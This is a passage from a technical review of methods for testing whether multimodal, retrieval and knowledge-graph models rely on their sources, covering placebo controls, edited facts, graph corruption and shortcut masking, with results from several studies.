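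That result also needs a placebo test, and Roth and colleagues ran one by swapping the concepts between datasets. Calling the satellite images "food" gave 47.8%, nearly as good as "land use". The four wrong concepts averaged 43.6%, so about 5 of the 8 points seem to depend on using the right concept, but this estimate is rough because the wrong concepts' scores varied so much. The evidence that the right concept matters is stronger for pets, where "breed" scored 86.7% and the best wrong concept scored 83.7%.

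### Replies to WaffleCLIP

If random text works by producing variants of the class name, a tester can block the effect by leaving the name out. *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?* (Ma, Rietdorf et al., 2024) gives each class one text with its name, such as "An image of apple pie", and descriptions without it, such as "crispy brown crust". A random string used in place of these descriptions should contribute nothing, because it has no class name to vary.

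GPT-3's descriptions also contributed little. They improved on plain CLIP by less than half a point on five of seven datasets, by 0.9 points on photographs of places, and by 2.4 points on satellite images. A separate test gave the class names no weight and used descriptions from another language model, Llama 3. Accuracy on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, was 11.7% with these descriptions and 0.08% with randomly assigned ones. Language-model descriptions can therefore contain information about the classes, even though GPT-3's added little to what CLIP already got from the names.

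Ma and colleagues then selected, for each image, five descriptions per candidate class that best separated it from similar classes. These raised accuracy to 49.9% on satellite images (9.0 points above CLIP) and 66.4% on flowers (3.6 points above CLIP). They conclude that descriptions help if they are well chosen.

However, the selection uses labelled training images, so some of the improvement may come from the labels. Ma and colleagues also ran the same procedure on a random pool, which controls for this. On satellite images, the random pool scored 40.8%, about the same as CLIP, so the whole gain came from the content of the real descriptions. On flowers, it scored 66.1%, 0.3 points below the real descriptions, so nearly all of the gain came from the selection procedure and not from the content of GPT-3's descriptions.

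*Data Descriptions from Large Language Models with Influence Estimation* (2025) also credits its gains to choosing the most informative descriptions, because its selection outperforms other sets of descriptions. That comparison supports the selection method, but it can't rule out a result like the one for flowers. Testing for that requires letting the same method select from random text.

### Extra images for a retriever

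The MIMIR retriever, which Lee and colleagues built alongside their RETINA benchmark, passes this kind of test. MIMIR extends MuKA by adding pictures of related things, which makes its index 2.3 times as large as MuKA's. A larger index might match more questions regardless of what the pictures show.

Lee and colleagues built two placebos by enlarging MuKA's index to the size of MIMIR's. One adds more vectors, the lists of numbers that the search compares. The other adds crops and mirror images of the main picture, one for each picture that MIMIR adds. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the right article was in the top five results.

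| What the retriever stores with each article | InfoSeek | E-VQA | RETINA, seen | RETINA, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One picture of the subject (MuKA) | 51.7 | 64.9 | 20.8 | 8.6 |
| The same, with extra vectors | 52.0 | 64.8 | 21.2 | 8.9 |
| The same, with extra views of the subject | 52.9 | 65.3 | 17.2 | 6.3 |
| Pictures of related things as well (MIMIR) | 53.3 | 65.8 | 43.2 | 36.9 |

On the seen RETINA questions, MIMIR gains 22.4 points in total. With the extra views as the placebo, the content effect is 26.0 points and the placebo effect is −3.6. Extra views of the subject presumably lower the score because RETINA's photographs show something else, so more views give the wrong articles more chances to match.

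Some of the 26 points come from two refinements in how MIMIR combines pictures with text, which the placebos lack. Without these refinements, the related pictures raised recall from 20.8% to 38.1%, still about 21 points above the version with extra views. When Lee and colleagues kept the number of pictures fixed but replaced 30% of them with unrelated ones, recall fell from 43.2% to 36.8%.

The conclusion doesn't carry over to the other benchmarks. On InfoSeek, MIMIR gained 1.6 points over MuKA, and adding only extra views of the subject gained 1.2, which leaves a content effect of 0.4 points. InfoSeek's photographs show the subject of the article, so extra views of it are useful and aren't a neutral placebo.

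In a further control, PreFLMR, the text-only retriever, received the related information as passages instead of pictures. Recall rose by 3.6 points on the seen RETINA questions but fell by 13.4 on InfoSeek and 20.8 on E-VQA. The appended passages apparently made articles match questions they don't answer.

### Headings from the wrong document

Text retrieval systems often split documents into passages and prefix each one with a heading path, such as the title and section name. Even a meaningless prefix changes the numbers that the search compares, so a gain from headings could come simply from adding text. In *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?*, Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund (2026) tested this with a shuffled placebo.

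The researchers took real heading paths from other documents and assigned them to passages at random, matching the number of heading levels, so the placebo had the format and typical length of a real path. To prevent leaks elsewhere in the test, they rejected generated questions that shared four consecutive words with the passage containing the answer or otherwise resembled it too closely. They also counted only the passage itself when scoring, so a heading could never count as evidence.

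The study used 951 generated questions about 200 Wikipedia articles and 4,303 questions from QASPER, a collection of research papers with questions that readers wrote. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a system places new evidence near the top of its first ten results.

| Prefix | Wikipedia | QASPER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.403 | 0.117 |
| Shuffled heading path | 0.403 | 0.109 |
| Real heading path | 0.413 | 0.125 |

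On Wikipedia, the shuffled paths made no difference, so the whole gain of about 0.01 from the real paths comes from their content. On QASPER, the shuffled paths lowered the score by 0.008 and the real ones raised it by about the same amount. The effect of content there is therefore 0.016, nearly twice the gain over using no prefix.

A path from another paper gives the passage a false source and may match it to questions about that other paper, so Kuehlkamp and colleagues aren't quite right to describe the shuffled paths as having no meaning for the passage. Some of the 0.016 could be harm from the false headings. A placebo of random words would help separate that harm from the rest of the 0.016, although it would no longer look like a heading.

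The study also shows why passage length matters in a control. Cutting documents at section boundaries instead of at fixed intervals improved the score by 0.041 on Wikipedia and 0.019 on QASPER, considerably more than adding headings did. Sections are often longer or shorter than a fixed interval, so the authors set the interval for each document to the average length of its sections. Otherwise, the gain could have come from a difference in passage length. The study measured only retrieval, so it doesn't show whether gains this small would make a model's answers more accurate.

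### Random demonstrations for a robot

Placebos can also do surprisingly well in robotics. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction and produces a robot's movements. In *When Does Retrieval Help?*, Liu, Köster and colleagues (2026) studied one that also uses stored expert demonstrations. At each step, the system retrieves four recorded moments that resemble the current camera image, along with the expert's next movements.

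A robot attempted 25 simulated tasks, such as putting a carton of milk in a basket, from ten starting scenes each. It succeeded in 40.0% of trials with demonstrations retrieved by image and in 26.0% with demonstrations drawn at random from the same store. Two other retrieval methods scored 36.8% and 40.4%. The content effect of retrieval by image is 14 percentage points, but random demonstrations still gave nearly two thirds of its success rate.

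The study has no run without demonstrations, so it can't show whether random demonstrations helped the model or whether it would have done as well without them. The model had already trained on 20 other tasks from the same benchmark and may have been able to complete some of the new ones unaided. Liu and colleagues recognise both possibilities, suggesting that the model either benefits from random demonstrations or tolerates irrelevant ones.

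Some of the random demonstrations were also relevant to the task being tested. Only about 4% came from that task, but five of the 25 tasks involve putting a grocery item in a basket, and others involve putting one on a tray. When the robot had to turn on a stove, retrieval by image mostly supplied demonstrations of another task, turning on a stove and putting a frying pan on it, and the robot succeeded every time. A random draw will sometimes include a similarly useful example.

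The choice of tasks, however, may have favoured retrieval by image over random retrieval. Liu and colleagues kept a task only if the robot had succeeded at least once in ten attempts using retrieval by image. This removed tasks on which retrieval by image failed but random demonstrations might occasionally have worked.

A run without demonstrations would show what the robot can do alone. However, the model's last stage of training included demonstrations, so removing them might itself lower performance. Demonstrations from tasks with different objects and movements would avoid that problem and leak less information about the task than demonstrations drawn at random from the same store.

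## Changing the facts in the source and watching the answer

The altered condition keeps the passage relevant and changes only the fact that gives the answer, unlike a placebo, which removes the source's useful content. If the model depends on the passage, its answer should change to the value the tester chose.

### A worked example

Suppose a model sees the photograph of Dominus Flevit and answers "1955" with no article. The tester then adds an invented passage, in which the church dates from 1955, had a restoration in 1980 and received a new organ in 1992. The altered version has 1938 in place of 1955 and is otherwise identical. The model's answer now falls into one of three groups:

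- It follows the source ("1938").
- It stays with memory ("1955").
- It does neither ("1980", "1945" or a refusal).

If the tester repeats this for 200 questions that the model can answer without a source, and 130 answers follow the source, 50 repeat the model's answer from memory and 20 do neither, the following rate is 65%. The other two figures are also worth reporting, because a model that answers "1980" has probably read the passage and picked the wrong date, while one that answers "1955" may not have read it.

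A control version helps rule out careless copying. It keeps 1955 as the construction date and adds that the owners bought the land in 1938. A model that answers "1938" here too has picked a date without connecting it to the construction. The tester also needs a scoring rule for replies such as "The article gives 1938, but the church dates from 1955", which a simple text match would count in two groups.

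Even a model that passes the control may only be able to repeat the edited fact. A harder question is whether the church is older than the Second World War, because the model has to combine 1938 from the passage with a date from memory. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) gave text-only models tasks of this kind in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*. One task stated that heavy rain makes deserts expand and asked whether heavy rain promotes cactus growth. GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored 90% or more when the premise agreed with the models' prior knowledge, but close to the 50% expected from guessing when it contradicted that knowledge. A high following rate on simple questions is therefore weak evidence that a model can reason with the facts it reads.

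### Known facts and invented subjects

The model already answers all 200 questions in the example correctly, so adding the true article would have no visible effect. Changing facts in the article can still show whether the model uses it.

Changing the facts in the source only works as a test if the tester knows what the model remembers. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) asked each question five times without evidence and kept it only if all five answers agreed. They then asked each remaining question three times with a contradicting passage, and counted the model as following the passage only if all three answers matched it. Under this strict second rule, a model that follows the passage on 80% of attempts, independently each time, would get a following rate of only 51% (0.8³).

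Another approach is to rule out memory as a source of answers. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) does this to test a method for storing a passage in added weights. It makes two copies of a passage that differ in a single made-up name, number or date, and asks the same question about both. A model that gives the right value for each copy can't have recalled either value. The paper also includes passages about fictional people and places, after checking that the model answers at chance level without the passage.

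Invented subjects may still be harder or easier to read about than real ones. *MemoReason* (2026), a text-only benchmark, controls for this by filling the same document templates with real and fictitious details, so that the structure and the question stay the same. With images, the source also has to link the picture to the invented name, because no model can recognise a church that doesn't exist. These tests show that a model can read the source, but since it has no memory of an invented subject, they don't show whether it would follow a source that contradicts its memory.

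### Edited text beside an image

In *Benchmarking Multimodal Knowledge Conflict for Large Multimodal Models*, Jia, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this competition with 1,573 pieces of knowledge. They recorded each model's answer without conflicting evidence, then supplied a picture with an altered description. Some descriptions misnamed the thing in the picture, such as calling the Empire State Building the "Eiffel Tower". Others gave a false fact about it, such as the wrong birth year for Elon Musk. The table gives the percentage of open-ended answers in each group.

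| Model | Wrong name: memory | Wrong name: source | Wrong name: neither | Wrong fact: memory | Wrong fact: source | Wrong fact: neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66 | 20 | 14 | 26 | 62 | 10 |
| InternVL3-8B | 60 | 19 | 22 | 27 | 53 | 20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 76 | 2 | 22 | 36 | 47 | 17 |

Jia and colleagues conclude that the models favour memory over external evidence. That holds for their averages, but on wrong facts all three models followed the source more often than memory. The wrong names are a different test, because the picture contradicts the source as well as memory does. The model can see that the building isn't the Eiffel Tower. The question format also mattered. With multiple-choice questions about wrong facts, each model stayed with memory slightly more often than it followed the source.

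*Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick, 2026) describes the experiment closest to the church example. The researchers put a false sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in Tokyo" before a question that either named the subject or showed a photograph of it. They kept only cases in which the model could identify the subject and recall the true fact, which left over 1,000 cases per model. For five of the seven models, the table gives the percentage of answers that matched the fact the model remembered rather than the false sentence.

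| Model | Artist: named | Artist: pictured | Country of building: named | Country of building: pictured | Year built: named | Year built: pictured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.6 | 37.4 | 2.2 | 83.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 13.1 | 6.7 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 25.9 | 74.5 | 88.8 | 98.9 | 56.3 | 68.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.0 | 52.2 | 21.8 | 34.8 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
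| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 14.5 | 24.5 | 35.2 | 55.5 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

Most models answered from memory more often when the question showed a photograph than when it named the subject. A tester who only named the subject would therefore overestimate how well the system follows its source in normal use. Gemma-3-27B was the exception, and size alone doesn't explain it, since the largest Qwen model still had a gap for artists and countries. Years were less of a problem for most models, perhaps because the false dates were within 20 years of the true ones, while the false countries came from a random list.

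Paraselli and colleagues attribute the gap to how long a model takes to recognise a photograph. A model processes its input in a series of layers, and with a written name, the early layers connect the name with the false sentence and suppress the usual recall of the fact. With a photograph, recognition comes later, when recall is already under way. To test this, they took the model's internal representation of the image from a late layer and inserted it into the first layer. Answers from memory then fell nearly to the level for written names.

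Memory answers also fell when the false sentence referred to "the entity pictured" and came with the same photograph as the question. They fell less when it came with a different photograph of the same subject. So a model may fail to follow an article because it hasn't connected the article with the picture in time. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't reliably close the gap between names and photographs. Ministral's memory answers, for example, fell by about 29 points for both, so the gap stayed almost the same.

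The format of the source also affects how often a model follows it. Lee, Yoon and Kim gave 13 models the same contradicting passage either as text or as an image of that text. On one dataset, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the image version 2.5 times as often as the text version. On another, the smaller of two LLaVA models followed the text version about twice as often as the image version. A rate measured on plain text may therefore not apply to a system that retrieves scanned pages, but the tester can edit the page images instead. *Read Before You Use* (2026) uses text recognition to find the answer in a stored image, then erases it and substitutes another value. The paper's own method for improving the use of stored images followed 57.4% of these edits.

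### Why following rates range so widely

Text-only studies have reported seemingly incompatible rates at which models follow altered facts in a passage. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compares Longpre and colleagues (2021), whose models ignored the passage about 47% of the time, with Xie and colleagues (2024), whose models followed it about 96% of the time. Longpre and colleagues swapped one name in an existing passage, which can leave other details that fit only the original. Xie and colleagues used newly written passages that were consistent throughout. In the church example, changing 1955 to 1985 would put the construction after the restoration, so a model could reasonably ignore the passage.

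This explanation is plausible, but Jeripity Venkata didn't test it by giving the same models both kinds of passage. The paper's own experiments, on 450 questions and five models, show three other reasons for the differences:

- An earlier answer. With only a false sentence before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time. When the model had already answered in a previous turn, the rate was 85.1%.
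- How well known the fact is. In that second set-up, Claude followed 95.3% of false sentences about the most obscure subjects and 71.7% of those about the most popular.
- The instruction. Told to use only the document, all five models followed it essentially every time. Told to use their own knowledge, with the same document in view, they followed it between 6% (GPT-5.5) and 71% (DeepSeek V3) of the time.

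The instruction had the largest effect, so a following rate means little without the exact prompt. The five models could answer only 40% to 62% of these questions without a document, so many of the answers that followed the false sentence replaced a wrong guess rather than a known fact. In one version of the test, Llama 4 Maverick followed the false sentence on 83.0% of the questions it had originally got wrong but only 56.6% of those it had got right. Studies should report results separately for questions the model couldn't answer.

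### When the image contradicts memory

Several studies edit the picture and supply no document, so the image is the source. These studies show how a model handles conflicts between its input and its memory, but not whether it would follow a retrieved article. Some also intervene inside the model to find which parts are responsible.

*When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) pairs pictures of absurd scenes with sentences to complete. One picture shows a wolf howling at the sun, and its sentence begins "The wolf is howling at the". Given only the text, LLaVA-NeXT favoured "moon". With pictures included, it favoured the common-sense answer in only 27% of 436 cases.

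Ortu and colleagues then looked for the attention heads involved, the small components that determine which parts of the input affect each step of the output. They picked 20 heads that favoured memory and 20 that favoured the image. Strengthening the first group and weakening the second raised the share of answers from memory to 74%, and the reverse lowered it to 16%. The same change to 100 random heads made little difference. Removing the parts of the picture that the image-favouring heads attended to most also raised the share, to about 80%, while removing random parts hardly affected it. This shows that the answer came from the unusual part of the scene, which an edited picture can't show on its own.

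Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, recoloured pictures of familiar objects and asked models for the objects' usual colour. A model shown a blue strawberry, for example, should answer that strawberries are usually red. Five models with 3 to 10 billion parameters answered correctly 92% to 96% of the time with ordinary pictures, but only 18% to 56% of the time with recoloured ones. Switching off 2.5% to 4.8% of the attention heads changed 68% to 96% of those remaining correct answers to the colour in the picture. It changed at most 7.5% of the answers to questions about the colour shown.

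Lietzow and colleagues conclude that these models use the image by default and need a small set of heads to override it. The result was similar but weaker on pictures of other odd scenes, where each model had only 17 to 33 usable examples. The researchers acknowledge that some of the heads may respond to the word "usually" rather than resolve a conflict, because they found the heads by comparing two questions about the same picture.

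Models don't always follow the image, either. *CounterCount* (2026) edited pictures of familiar subjects to change the number of some feature, then asked 16 models to count it. Their accuracy fell from 91.6% on normal pictures to 49.5% on edited ones, and most of the wrong answers were the usual number. People still scored near 100%. Colour is probably easier to perceive than an exact count, which would explain why memory influences counting more. *Chartographer* (2026) redraws charts with new data and separates answers that change correctly, answers that change to a wrong value and answers that stay the same. On one chart that required comparing irregular bands, the models whose answers are shown kept their old answers, perhaps because the new chart looked so similar. When a model can't see an edit, it has no reason to change its answer, so it will appear to prefer memory.

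### Should a model follow false evidence?

A good model should reject a claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, and it has to read the claim to do so. A low following rate may therefore reflect good judgement, which is a serious problem for any test that treats following as success. Testers can reduce this problem in two ways.

The edits should be plausible. The new value should be of the same type as the old one and fit everything else in the passage and the picture. Some of the random substitutions in Jeripity Venkata's study were implausible, such as one that made an Assyrian king from about 1800 BC the father of the American politician Rand Paul. A model should be much less likely to reject an edit that changes a little-known church's date from 1955 to 1938.

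A test can also record whether the model detects the conflict. Jia and colleagues asked models directly whether the evidence conflicted with what they knew. Qwen2.5-VL-7B reported a conflict for 87% of the wrong names and 51% of the wrong facts. It also answered from memory more often on the wrong names, which is consistent with rejecting evidence it recognised as false. InternVL3-8B reported a conflict for only 44% of the wrong names, compared with 67% of the wrong facts, yet it answered from memory on 60% of the names and 27% of the facts. Recognising the evidence as false can't explain why it relied on memory more often for names.

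These are averages over separate tests, so they don't show whether a model detected the conflict on the questions where it kept its answer. To find out, a tester can match the two results question by question. If a model keeps its memorized answer but reports a conflict, it probably processed the source and overrode it. If it reports no conflict, it more likely didn't process the source or failed to connect it with the picture. The detection question should be asked in a separate run, since asking it first may change the answer. That run also needs unaltered passages as a control, because some models report conflicts in those too. GPT-4o mini did so in 34% of the unaltered factual passages.

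In ordinary use, a conflict often arises because the retriever has found the wrong article, and rejecting it is then correct. Hong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *CC-VQA*, studied such conflicts without editing any facts. Their method has the model write down what it already knows, compares this with the retrieved text and looks for visual details that could settle the disagreement, such as the shape of a mushroom's stem. It also gives less weight to sentences that have little to do with the question. On 10,000 InfoSeek questions, the share of answers that retrieval corrected rose from 16.82% to 18.63%, and the paper's measure of harm fell from 10.53% to 7.69%. (The paper defines harm inconsistently, once as a share of previously correct answers, so subtracting it from the first figure would be unsafe.)

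Because corrections rose while harm fell, the method didn't simply make the model ignore its sources. When the correct section was added to the retrieved text, the method also raised accuracy from 55.3% to 66.5%. These results show how well the model chooses between sources. A model that follows every passage it reads could still score badly, so the results complement a test with edited facts but can't replace it.

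### Withdrawing the evidence by degrees

Testers can remove the true evidence in steps, without adding false evidence, and check whether the benefit of the source shrinks with it. *Found but Not Read* (Xia, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) did this with questions about long documents. A small model, Qwen3-VL-2B, received images of 16 retrieved pages, either alone or with text extracted from those pages. The extracted text, which was the source under test, raised accuracy by 13 to 16 points, although the same words were already visible in the images.

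To find out whether this advantage depended on the evidence, they replaced the gold pages with pages that the retriever had ranked lower. They kept the total at 16 pages, so removing evidence didn't shorten the input. Every level used the same questions, 938 that needed two pages and 1,025 that needed one. The table gives the advantage of adding extracted text, in percentage points.

| Gold pages among the 16 | Two-page questions | One-page questions |
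|---|---|---|
| All | 12.5 | 14.9 |
| Half | 6.6 | – |
| None | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| None, and the answer appears nowhere in the extracted text | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| None, with text from another document | 0.0 | −0.9 |

Removing the gold pages makes the questions harder with or without extracted text, so the relevant measure is the change in the advantage:

(text − no text) with gold pages − (text − no text) without them

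This was 9.5 points for two-page questions (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 12.3) and 10.6 points for one-page questions (95% confidence interval 7.3 to 14.0). The gold pages therefore account for roughly three quarters of the advantage.

The last two rows of the table help explain the others. After the main page containing an answer is removed, the answer may still appear in a summary or page header. A text search found it in the remaining extracted text for 4.8% of two-page questions and 12.4% of one-page questions. Excluding these questions left an advantage of 2.8 points for both types. Text from an unrelated document, packed in the same way, had no detectable effect, so the remaining advantage seems to come from other information in the right document rather than from the extra text itself.

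The search looked only for the answer's exact wording, so it would miss a paraphrase such as "the mid-fifties" for 1955. Some of the 2.8 points could therefore still come from evidence the researchers meant to remove. Withdrawing pages also shows only that the answers depend on the gold pages, whereas editing a date can show which fact on a page the model used.

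## Testing whether a knowledge graph is read

A knowledge graph stores each fact as a triple, meaning two things, called nodes, joined by a named relation, called an edge. An example is (Dominus Flevit, year of construction, 1955). Many systems convert part of the graph into numbers and never give the model the facts as text. This makes it harder to test whether a model uses a graph than whether it uses an article, where a tester can edit a date.

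Much of the evidence comes from text-only systems that use ConceptNet, a graph of everyday knowledge with edges such as (child, at location, classroom). A typical system takes a question such as "Where does a child likely sit at a desk?" with several answer options and scores each option in four steps.

1. A text encoder turns the question and one option, say "schoolroom", into a list of numbers, h_text.
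2. The system picks out the part of the graph that contains the concepts in the question and the option.
3. A graph encoder turns this part into a second list, h_graph.
4. A classifier computes a score from both lists.

The system then chooses the option with the highest score:

score(question, option) = classifier(h_text, h_graph)

The classifier may learn to give h_graph little weight, just as a generator may ignore its documents. The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) describes how current language models may also receive a graph as encoded tokens or as a written list of triples. A tester can edit a written list like any other passage.

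### What a tester can corrupt

A system with a graph encoder has four parts that a tester can corrupt separately:

- Relation labels. "Year of construction" becomes "year of demolition", but the church and 1955 remain linked.
- Connections. The edge now leads from the church to 1938, or disappears.
- Node content. The church keeps its edges, but the numbers that represent it now belong to another node.
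- The whole graph vector. Zeros, random numbers or the vector from another question take the place of h_graph.

Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, tried versions of all four. They trained two text-only models, RN and MHGRN, with the original ConceptNet and then froze them, so that the models couldn't adapt to a damaged graph. They then corrupted every edge in one of five ways:

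1. They swapped the labels of randomly chosen pairs of edges.
2. They gave each edge the label that a separate scoring model rated least plausible.
3. They rewired each edge to a node that had not been its neighbour.
4. They deleted all but ten edges in the entire graph.
5. They trained a program to choose new labels that were implausible but kept accuracy high.

In further runs they replaced the node and relation vectors, or all of h_graph. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, and OpenBookQA, which has elementary science questions with four options each. The figures for the five corruptions are averages over three runs.

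| What the model receives | CommonsenseQA, RN | CommonsenseQA, MHGRN | OpenBookQA, RN | OpenBookQA, MHGRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No graph (a separate text model) | 53.4 | 53.4 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| Original graph | 56.9 | 57.2 | 66.8 | 68.0 |
| Swapped labels | 53.4 | 53.4 | 67.0 | 67.3 |
| Least plausible labels | 53.4 | 52.2 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Rewired edges | 53.4 | 52.2 | 66.6 | 67.0 |
| Ten edges left | 52.2 | 51.0 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
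| Learned labels | 55.2 | 55.5 | 67.3 | 67.7 |
| Random node and relation vectors | 53.0 | 54.0 | 64.5 | 64.9 |
| Random graph vector | 52.6 | 52.5 | 64.8 | 65.9 |
| Zeros for the graph vector | 53.1 | 54.0 | 64.8 | 66.4 |

Raman and colleagues write that one can corrupt the graph extensively "with little to no effect on performance". That is true of OpenBookQA but not of CommonsenseQA, where the graph added 3.5 points for RN and 3.8 for MHGRN, and all four simple corruptions removed the whole gain. In their slides for a conference talk, Raman and colleagues show only the OpenBookQA results for MHGRN before concluding that such models don't use graphs in a way that makes sense to people.

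The CommonsenseQA results suggest that the models depended on the graph's content. One likely reason is that the questions were built from ConceptNet, so the graph often contains the link that a question is about. However, the exact figures may be unreliable, because RN scored an identical 53.42% under three very different corruptions.

The result also depends on how many edges are corrupted. MHGRN's accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell to the level of the text model once 60% of the edges had implausible labels. When labels were swapped between edges instead, accuracy fell that far only when all the edges were included. Swapping is a milder change because two random edges may already have the same label.

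### Gains that survive without the graph

On OpenBookQA, RN did as well with ten edges as with the full graph, so the edges seem to have contributed nothing at test time. Yet RN scored 4.8 points higher than the text model. When zeros replaced the graph vector, so that the classifier received nothing from the graph, RN kept 2.8 of those 4.8 points and MHGRN kept 4.4 of its 6.0-point gain. Training with a graph may have improved the text encoder, for example by regularising it, or the separate training runs may have differed by chance.

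The other 2.0 points may not come from facts either. RN builds its vector from paths through the graph, and a graph with ten edges has hardly any. Its encoder probably produced nearly the same vector for every question, and the classifier had probably adjusted to that vector but not to zeros. Raman and colleagues interpret the poor results with zeros and random vectors as evidence that the corrupted graphs still held useful information, which is hard to believe of a graph with ten edges. An average vector would be a better control than zeros.

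Another experiment, on film recommendations, shows why it helps to corrupt labels and connections separately. One model, RippleNet, had a ranking score of 91.3 without a graph and 97.5 with one. Swapping the labels did not change the score, but rewiring the connections lowered it to 93.4. RippleNet evidently used the connections and not the labels, so a tester who corrupted only the labels would have wrongly concluded that it did not use the graph.

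### When the corruption learns the answers

The fifth corruption uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a reward. The program repeatedly picks an edge and gives it one of the labels that fit it worst. For the question sets, the reward rises as the frozen model's predictions get closer to the true answers. The resulting labels were about as implausible as those in the second corruption, but on CommonsenseQA they preserved 1.8 of RN's 3.5 points and 2.1 of MHGRN's 3.8.

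This reward can lead the program to put information about the answers into the graph. Suppose the frozen model is more likely to choose options surrounded by edges labelled "not desires". The program can then attach that label to edges near correct answers. The model would choose those answers more often, even though the label would be nonsense to a person.

How serious this is depends on which questions supplied the reward. If they were the test questions, the corrupted graph may contain leaked test answers. Neither the conference paper nor the earlier workshop version by Raman and colleagues specifies the questions. In both, the recommendation task used validation data, so the reward here probably did too. That would rule out a direct leak, but a label chosen to help with a validation question may also help with a test question that relies on the same edge.

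In either case, the learned labels are poor evidence that the models ignore the graph. A model that ignored labels would score the same with learned labels as with merely implausible ones, but on CommonsenseQA, RN scored 1.8 points higher with the learned labels and MHGRN 3.3 points higher. The result better supports the narrower claim that labels can help the model without making sense to a person. The workshop version concluded that the models did not use the graph faithfully. The conference paper's conclusion, that they did not use it in a human-like way, fits the evidence better. A useful control would be to train the same program on one set of questions and test it on others that share no edges with them.

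Raman and colleagues also asked people to rate the graph paths that MHGRN weighted most heavily. The ratings were low even for the original graph, and the raters agreed only slightly with each other. The readability and usability columns appear to be swapped between the two versions of the paper, so the detailed comparison between the graphs is unreliable.

### A model that only counts edges

In *GNN Is a Counter?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) looked for the simplest model that could do the same job as a graph network. They first pruned three graph networks, removing weights that were not needed to maintain accuracy. The layers that process the initial node content were not needed, but those that process edge and node types were.

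They then built Graph Soft Counter, which works as follows:

1. It gives each edge a number between 0 and 1, based only on the edge's relation and the kinds of nodes it joins, such as a concept from the question and one from the answer.
2. It adds these numbers up along the edges, in two rounds.
3. It adds the total to a score from the text encoder.

The counter has about 3,000 trainable weights in its graph part, compared with 2.8 million in QA-GNN, the best of the three networks. It doesn't receive the nodes' content, so it can distinguish "desk" from "patio" only by their edges. An even simpler version counts how often each type of edge occurs and passes the counts to a small network. The table gives accuracy in percent, with RoBERTa-large as the text encoder throughout.

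| Model | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| Text encoder alone | 68.7 | 64.8 |
| KagNet | 69.0 | – |
| MHGRN | 71.1 | 66.9 |
| QA-GNN | 73.4 | 67.8 |
| Simple edge counts | 74.1 | – |
| Graph Soft Counter | 74.5 | 70.3 |

The counter's lead over QA-GNN on CommonsenseQA is small, and Wang and colleagues took the larger networks' scores from earlier work, so it is safer to say that counting matches these networks than that it beats them. On OpenBookQA, the text encoder's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.4 points between runs, which makes it more plausible that chance contributed to the 2.8 points that RN kept without its graph.

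Unlike a corruption test, which shows what one trained model depends on, the match shows only that counting is enough to do well on the benchmark. QA-GNN might still do something more elaborate that doesn't raise its score. Wang and colleagues found that the counter's correct answers overlap more with those of other graph networks than with those of a model without one. But two runs of the counter itself were both right on only 69% of the questions, so overlap is a rough way to tell whether two models work alike.

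The graph still helps the counter, which relies on its edges and scored 5.8 points higher with them than the text encoder did on CommonsenseQA. But the result undermines the claim that a model must follow chains of facts to score well. A tester could check whether a larger network follows such chains by shuffling which nodes the edges join in each question's graph, while keeping the number of edges of each type the same. Accuracy should fall if the network follows chains and hold steady if it only counts edges.

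### Brand names in advertisements

Graph-based models that take images can use the simpler shortcut of matching words. Ye, Zhang and Kovashka (2021), in *Breaking Shortcuts by Masking for Robust Visual Reasoning*, studied a task in which a model must match an advertisement with a statement such as "I should buy Nike sneakers because they protect my feet". Their system reads the slogans in the picture and looks up each word in DBpedia, a public knowledge base. For "Nike", it finds descriptions of a sportswear company, a goddess and an asteroid. It joins the image regions, slogans and descriptions in a graph and learns a weight for each edge, so it can give irrelevant descriptions little influence.

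Adding the descriptions made almost no difference. With 15 statements to choose from, the system's first choice was correct for 87.3% of advertisements with or without the descriptions. The system could choose a statement by matching its brand name to the one in the slogan. In the examples shown, the learned weights on the descriptions were close to zero. Ye and colleagues also had people mark which descriptions helped explain each advertisement. The description with the highest weight was a helpful one only 25.2% of the time.

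They tried to block the shortcut with three masks. One drops each slogan with a probability of 0.5 during training. Another hides the looked-up word in the correct statements with the same probability, only during training. The third always hides the word in the descriptions, so the system reads that an unnamed thing "is a sportswear company". The table shows the average rank (lower is better) of the correct statements on a harder test with 500 options, and how often the top-weighted description was helpful.

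| System | Average rank | Helpful description, % |
|---|---|---|
| No descriptions, no masks | 30.1 | – |
| Descriptions, no masks | 30.0 | 25.2 |
| Words hidden in statements and descriptions | 29.6 | 25.9 |
| Slogans dropped, words hidden in statements | 27.7 | 54.4 |
| Slogans dropped, words hidden in descriptions | 26.0 | 53.0 |
| All three masks | 25.1 | 52.6 |

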